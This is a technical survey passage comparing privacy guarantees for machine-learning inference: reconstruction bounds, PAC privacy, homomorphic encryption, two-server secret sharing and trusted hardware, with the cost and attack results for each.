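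Hwang and colleagues estimated the prior with public diffusion models, whose noise predictions provide the score directly. The result can be checked because the true $S$ is at least as large in every direction as the inverse of the data's covariance. The new estimates sometimes violated this bound, but less often and less severely than those from the earlier method.

Since an absolute pixel error is hard to interpret, they also propose the "ratio to ceiling", the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bound without any encoding to the bound with it. A value of 0 means that the encoding doesn't lower the bound. On CIFAR-10, reconstructions revealed little at values below 0.01, but some MNIST digits were still readable at 0.005, where the bound was only 0.5% lower than without the encoding.

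MNIST digits of the same class look alike, so a server that learns only that an image shows a 7 can output the average 7, which is often a good likeness. Identifying one of ten classes takes about 3.3 bits, and an encoding that supports accurate classification has to reveal that much. Hwang and colleagues conclude that any paper claiming to prevent such reconstructions of MNIST while keeping high accuracy probably used a weak attack.

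### PAC privacy

*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) lets the owner decide what counts as a successful attack, such as a reconstruction within a certain distance or the correct name from a list. The owner draws an input from a distribution and releases its encoding. The attacker knows the distribution and the encoder, and has unlimited computing power. The encoder is PAC private (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory) if no such attacker succeeds with more than a stated probability.

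The main theorem uses the mutual information between the input and its encoding. Let $q$ be the best success rate without the encoding and $p$ the rate with it. If the mutual information is $B$, then

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le B.$$

The left-hand side measures how far the attacker's success rate has moved, and an attacker can't extract more information from an encoding than it contains. In the paper's example, an attacker starts with a 1% chance of picking the right record out of 100. If the mutual information is 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), that chance rises to at most 36%.

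The formula also limits honest classifiers, so it shows how much information a task needs and what else that information could reveal:

| Mutual information (nats) | Accuracy, two classes | Accuracy, ten classes | Re-identification among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 26% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 50% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 69% | 16% |
| 2 | 100% | 95% | 28% |

Under local differential privacy, an encoding that allowed 95% accuracy on two equally common classes could limit re-identification to 0.2%. The limit from mutual information here is weaker, at 8.6%, because mutual information is an average. For example, an encoder that sends one original in 20 unchanged and nothing for the others also has a mutual information below 0.5.

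To keep the mutual information within a budget, the owner encodes many sample inputs, measures how much the encodings vary in each direction, and adds more Gaussian noise where they vary more. The owner doesn't need to analyse the encoder or know its Lipschitz constant. If the encodings vary in two directions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, noise with variances of 110 and 11 keeps the mutual information below 0.5 nats. The paper's simpler method adds equal noise in both directions and needs a variance of 101 in each, for a total of 202 instead of 121.

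This helps most when encodings vary in only a few directions. If 512 numbers vary independently by the same amount, the noise in each must be about 23 times as large as its variation.

The calculation can also overestimate the noise needed. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) shows that the formula behind it is exact only if the noisy output is Gaussian. For example, an encoder that sends either 100 or −100 with equal probability, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, reveals at most one bit (0.69 nats), but the formula gives 4.6 nats.

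*SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) applies PAC privacy to database queries. With its budget of 1/4, an attacker guessing whether the database used a certain record can be right at most about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing. In *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding* (2024), Xiao, Suh and Devadas apply PAC privacy to instance encoding. They add noise to data that its owner has multiplied by a secret matrix, blended or shuffled, and calculate how much the result leaks. They report a much better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than earlier ways of calculating the leak. They also prove that an encoding cannot be cryptographically secure in the worst case if a model can usefully learn from it. Hwang and colleagues point out that nobody has tested these PAC bounds against realistic attacks.

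### Low pixel accuracy can still expose a patient

The Fisher-information bounds and PAC privacy both average over inputs. If an encoder completely exposed 1% of patients and revealed nothing about the others, the average reconstruction error would fall by only about 1%. Maeng and colleagues suggest calculating dFIL for each input and handling those that leak too much separately. But if others can see that the phone refused to send an input, the refusal reveals something about that input.

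The dependence on an estimated prior may be easier to fix. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (October 2026) bounds the expected error of any reconstruction as a fraction of the lowest error possible without the encoding. It estimates the data's entropy from samples at a stated confidence level, so the owner knows how likely the estimate is to be wrong because of sampling error.

For a hospital, the more serious problem is that pixel error can barely change when a small but important detail is missing. Suppose a tumour covers 10×10 pixels of a 256×256 scan and changes their brightness by 0.3. Leaving it out of a reconstruction adds only 0.00014 to the mean squared error. A guarantee that the error is at least 0.01 therefore doesn't stop the server from seeing the tumour.

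An encoding can also reveal a person's identity while barely lowering the reconstruction error. About 33 bits can single out one person among eight billion, but for an image of 3,072 independent Gaussian values, 33 bits can reduce the best possible squared error by only about 1.5%. Xiao and Devadas therefore recommend measuring the risk of identification for images and text, instead of the distance between the original and the reconstruction.

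## What do the cryptographic and hardware alternatives guarantee and cost?

Encryption, unlike a bound on reconstruction error, protects the whole input, whatever the attacker knows about inputs in general. It either makes computation slow or requires a second server that must stay independent of the first. Trusted hardware is much faster, but its users have to trust the chip.

| | What the server learns | What the guarantee rests on | What would void it |
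|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The input's length and the running time | The hardness of a mathematical problem | A solution to that problem, or theft of the client's key |
| Two servers with secret shares | The same | The servers' independence | Collusion between the servers, or between one of them and whoever prepared their keys |
| Trusted hardware | Much the same | The chip's design and its secret keys | Physical tampering, side channels or a stolen signing key |

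### One encrypted layer

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models. The client turns its prompt into embeddings, encrypts them, and sends them with evaluation keys, which let the server compute on ciphertexts but not decrypt them. The server holds the model's weights unencrypted and returns an encrypted result.

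Most such systems use an encryption scheme called CKKS. In a toy version, the key is a single number, $s = 7$, and all arithmetic wraps around at 10,000. To encrypt $x$, the client picks a random $a$ and a small random error $e$, and sends the pair $(a, b)$, where

$$b = 100x + e - a s.$$

With $a = 1{,}234$ and $e = 2$, the number 3 becomes (1234, 1664). With $a = 4{,}321$ and $e = 1$, the number 5 becomes (4321, 254). The client decrypts by computing $as + b$, which gives 302 and 501, and dividing each result by 100.

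Suppose a layer computes $2x_1 + 4x_2$. The server doubles the first pair, multiplies the second by 4 and adds the results, which gives (9752, 4344). The client decrypts this to 2,608, which represents 26.08. The correct answer is 26, and the extra 0.08 is accumulated error.

Anyone could guess a key this small. In real CKKS, $a$, $b$ and the key are polynomials, typically with 65,536 coefficients. The ring learning with errors (RLWE) assumption is that nobody without the key can efficiently tell pairs $(a, b)$ from random ones. Without the errors, a single known input would reveal the key by ordinary algebra. The client must also never show the server its exact decrypted numbers, because a server that learned the value 302 could solve $1{,}234s + 1{,}664 = 302$ for the key.

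A real ciphertext packs up to 32,768 numbers, which the server can add, multiply or rotate all at once. To multiply the encrypted list (3,5) by a matrix with rows (2,4) and (1,3), the server does the following:

1. It makes a rotated copy, which contains (5,3). This takes an evaluation key, because rotation also changes the key that decrypts the result.
2. It multiplies the original by the matrix's diagonal, (2,3), to get (6,15). It multiplies the rotated copy by the remaining entries, (4,1), to get (20,3).
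3. It adds the two ciphertexts to get (26,18), the correct output.
4. It rescales the result. Real weights are fractions, so the server has to scale them up as well, and must then divide the product by the extra factor.

Rescaling shrinks the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. After a limited number of multiplications in a row, the server has to restore it with a compute-intensive operation called bootstrapping. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured one bootstrap at about 19 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

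Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol. A dishonest server still couldn't decrypt the prompt, but it could run a cheaper model or return a wrong answer, and the protocol wouldn't detect it.

### Why nonlinear functions are expensive

CKKS can only add and multiply, so the server has to approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots with polynomials. Fan and colleagues give a bound in which the degree needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the input range. Language models produce a few values far larger than the rest, and these outliers widen the range for every number in the ciphertext. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduced the outliers by putting fixed tokens before the prompt and rotating the hidden states, but one step of softmax still needed polynomials of degree 128.

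*ROSETTA* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nonlinear functions accounted for over 70% of the time an earlier system needed to generate a token. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, softmax needs 1,024 exponentials with a narrow range of inputs but only one reciprocal, with a wide range. CKKS is efficient for the exponentials because it computes them all at once. Another scheme, TFHE, looks up one encrypted number at a time in a table, which suits the reciprocal. Softmax took 44.1 seconds with CKKS alone, 57.9 seconds with TFHE alone, and 22.2 seconds with CKKS for the exponentials and TFHE for the reciprocal.

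### What encrypted language models cost

These are some of the best times published in 2026. The first four rows give the time to read an input, and the last two give the time to write each new token.

| Task | Hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, one query | One H100 | 15.0 s | You and colleagues |
| BERT-base, one query | Eight H100s | 4.9 s | You and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, reading 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s | You and colleagues |
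| Llama-3-8B, reading 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s | You and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, each new token | One A100 | 5.2 min | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B, each new token | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 s | Park and colleagues |

Progress has been fast. A 2025 system called THOR took 602 seconds for a BERT-base query on an A100, and You et al. reduced this to 24.6 seconds on the same type of processor.

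The 33 seconds for Llama-2-7B is for a prompt of up to 4,096 tokens in which only the last 128 are encrypted, so the user has to put everything private at the end. Park and colleagues also leave out the step that chooses the next token. Normally the client decrypts the model's output, chooses the token and sends it back, so it has to stay online until the response is finished. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) let the server choose tokens under encryption. With GPT-2 small, a far smaller model, this took 4,630 seconds to read the prompt and then 544 seconds per token on an H100.

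The amount of data is manageable. The embeddings of 128 tokens for Llama-3-8B are 524,288 numbers, which fit into 16 ciphertexts. With the parameters that Yu and colleagues use, the ciphertexts total less than half a gigabyte. The client also needs to upload evaluation keys, but can do so just once.

Accuracy is no longer the main obstacle. *MOAI* (2026) reports a negligible effect on Llama-3-8B's scores in language-understanding tests. Yu and colleagues found that the same model's perplexity rose by 1.6% on average, compared with 30% for an older method that used TFHE for every nonlinear function.

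Encrypted inference is still too slow for many uses. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, estimate that it is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference, and consider it impractical for many uses in which a person waits for the answer. Only 20% of the implementations they surveyed both run a standard model without changes and encrypt the whole prompt. A chatbot that takes minutes per word is useless, but a clinic could wait 15 seconds for BERT to classify a letter.

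Training is much further from practical use. At the speed of You and colleagues, one H100 would need 8.5 days to run just the forward pass on a million tokens in batches of 128, and developers train large models on trillions. After the first update, the weights also depend on private data, so they must be encrypted too, and multiplying two encrypted matrices takes far more computation than multiplying an encrypted one by a plain one. *Encryption-friendly LLM Architecture* (2025) therefore concentrates on fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights.

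### Splitting the input between two servers

Secure computation between two servers is faster. In *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), the client splits each number into two shares that look random and gives one to each server. If the weights are public, each server can compute the linear layers on its own shares. To compute a nonlinear function of $x$, the servers reveal $x + r$ to each other, where $r$ is a random mask that neither of them knows. They then use keys prepared in advance to obtain shares of the result.

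Suppose numbers wrap around at 100. If $x = 26$ and the mask is $r = 51$, the servers get 77, which is equally likely for every $x$. Reusing the mask for $x = 30$ would give them 81 and reveal that the two inputs differ by 4, so each mask and its keys can be used only once.

A BERT-base query takes 1.15 seconds and matches the accuracy of the earlier system that Ma and colleagues use for comparison. The servers exchange 0.89 gigabytes and use up 13.7 gigabytes of one-time keys. The time excludes preparing those keys, and delivering them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take nearly two minutes. Larger models take longer. PUMA, an older multiparty system, took about five minutes per token with LLaMA-7B.

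If the two servers collude, they can add their shares and read the input. Whoever prepares the keys also knows the masks and could unmask the values with one server's help. Belikov and Fedotov consider independent operators hard to find. A contract between two companies is a weaker basis for privacy than a hard mathematical problem, since a court or a merger could bring both servers under one authority.

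The client can also take the place of the second server. In *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the server computes linear layers under homomorphic encryption, and the client and server jointly compute the nonlinear functions on secret shares. This was 1.9 to 3.5 times as fast as purely homomorphic systems on BERT-base. Collusion between servers is no longer a concern, but the client has to take part in every layer.

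### Replacing a cryptographic step with a shuffle

SAFHIRE, a system from 2025, has a simpler way to avoid computing nonlinear functions on encrypted data. The server computes each linear layer on ciphertexts, and the client decrypts the result, applies ReLU and encrypts it again. The client's data stays private, but the client sees the output of every layer and could use it to work out the server's weights. To prevent this, the server shuffles the outputs before returning them. ReLU is applied to each number separately, so shuffling doesn't change the values it produces, only their order.

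Kim and Lee (2026) broke this protection in *Shuffling is Not Enough*. The client can send any input, including one that is 1 in a single position and 0 elsewhere. The layer's output is then one column of its weight matrix, plus a constant for each output. Suppose the column is (3, −1, 2), the constants are zero, and the client receives the shuffled, noisy values (2.1, 3.2, −0.9). Decryption noise must stay below half the spacing between possible values for the system to give correct results, so rounding removes it and leaves (2, 3, −1). Sorting then gives (−1, 2, 3) for any shuffle.

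A layer with $d$ inputs takes $d + 1$ queries, including an all-zero query to recover the constants. Kim and Lee attacked all 21 convolutional layers of an image classifier, ResNet-20, with 5,712 queries and made no errors. Shuffling the outputs afresh for every query made no difference. If the server also shuffles a layer's inputs afresh each time, the client can't choose which column it gets, but about 5,400 queries are enough to collect every column of the widest layer.

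The attack recovers the values in each column but not their order. The client can't rebuild the model from these values but can use them to identify it. Kim and Lee could tell apart 20 copies of ResNet-20 that differed only in their random starting points, and correctly traced 15 fine-tuned models to their originals. A client could use this to discover that a company had built its secret model on a particular public one.

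The SAFHIRE paper argued that noise and shuffling together provide differential privacy. But that guarantee is about distinguishing between two inputs to one model, whereas the secret here is which model the server has. The guarantee also does not hold even for inputs, because noise that rounding can remove never makes two different outputs look alike. With 100 times as much noise, the attack still identified every model. With 1,000 times as much, it identified only one in 20, but the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 82% to 59%. Keeping the intermediate results encrypted or secret-shared would stop the attack, but it would add the overhead that shuffling was supposed to avoid.

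### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that the machine's operating system can't read. The chip signs a statement of which program it is running, and the client checks this signature before sending data encrypted for that program. The model runs on the unencrypted prompt inside the environment at nearly normal speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured throughput losses of under 10% on CPUs and 4% to 8% on H100 GPUs.

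Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp already use this approach at scale, answering AI requests on servers that must prove which software they run.

The guarantee fails if someone tampers with the machine. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that place a small device between a server's processor and its memory. The device for Battering RAM costs about $50. WireTap and TEE.fail work because the chips always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way, a weakness that secure ciphers avoid by using fresh randomness. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass for a trusted one, and clients will send it their data.

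Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their chips' security guarantees. Belikov and Fedotov exclude them from GELO's guarantee too, along with side channels such as timing, and note that some confidential graphics processors leave their main memory unencrypted. These exclusions matter because the attacker in GELO's scenario is the cloud operator, who owns the machines and can open them. Trusted hardware protects well against a remote intruder or a curious employee without access to the building, but its protection against the operator depends on how well others can supervise the data centre.

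### What the answers still reveal

None of these methods limits what the client learns from the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues point out that access to a model can be enough for membership inference, or finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. A user of a hospital's encrypted diagnostic model might therefore discover that a certain patient's scan was used to train it.

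An attacker can also copy much of the model's ability from its answers. Kim and Lee trained a new network to imitate ResNet-20's output scores on 5,000 images, without using anything from the shuffling attack. The new network reached 71.6% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the original. Adding the recovered weight statistics raised its accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points, so most of what the new network learned came from outputs the server intended to provide.
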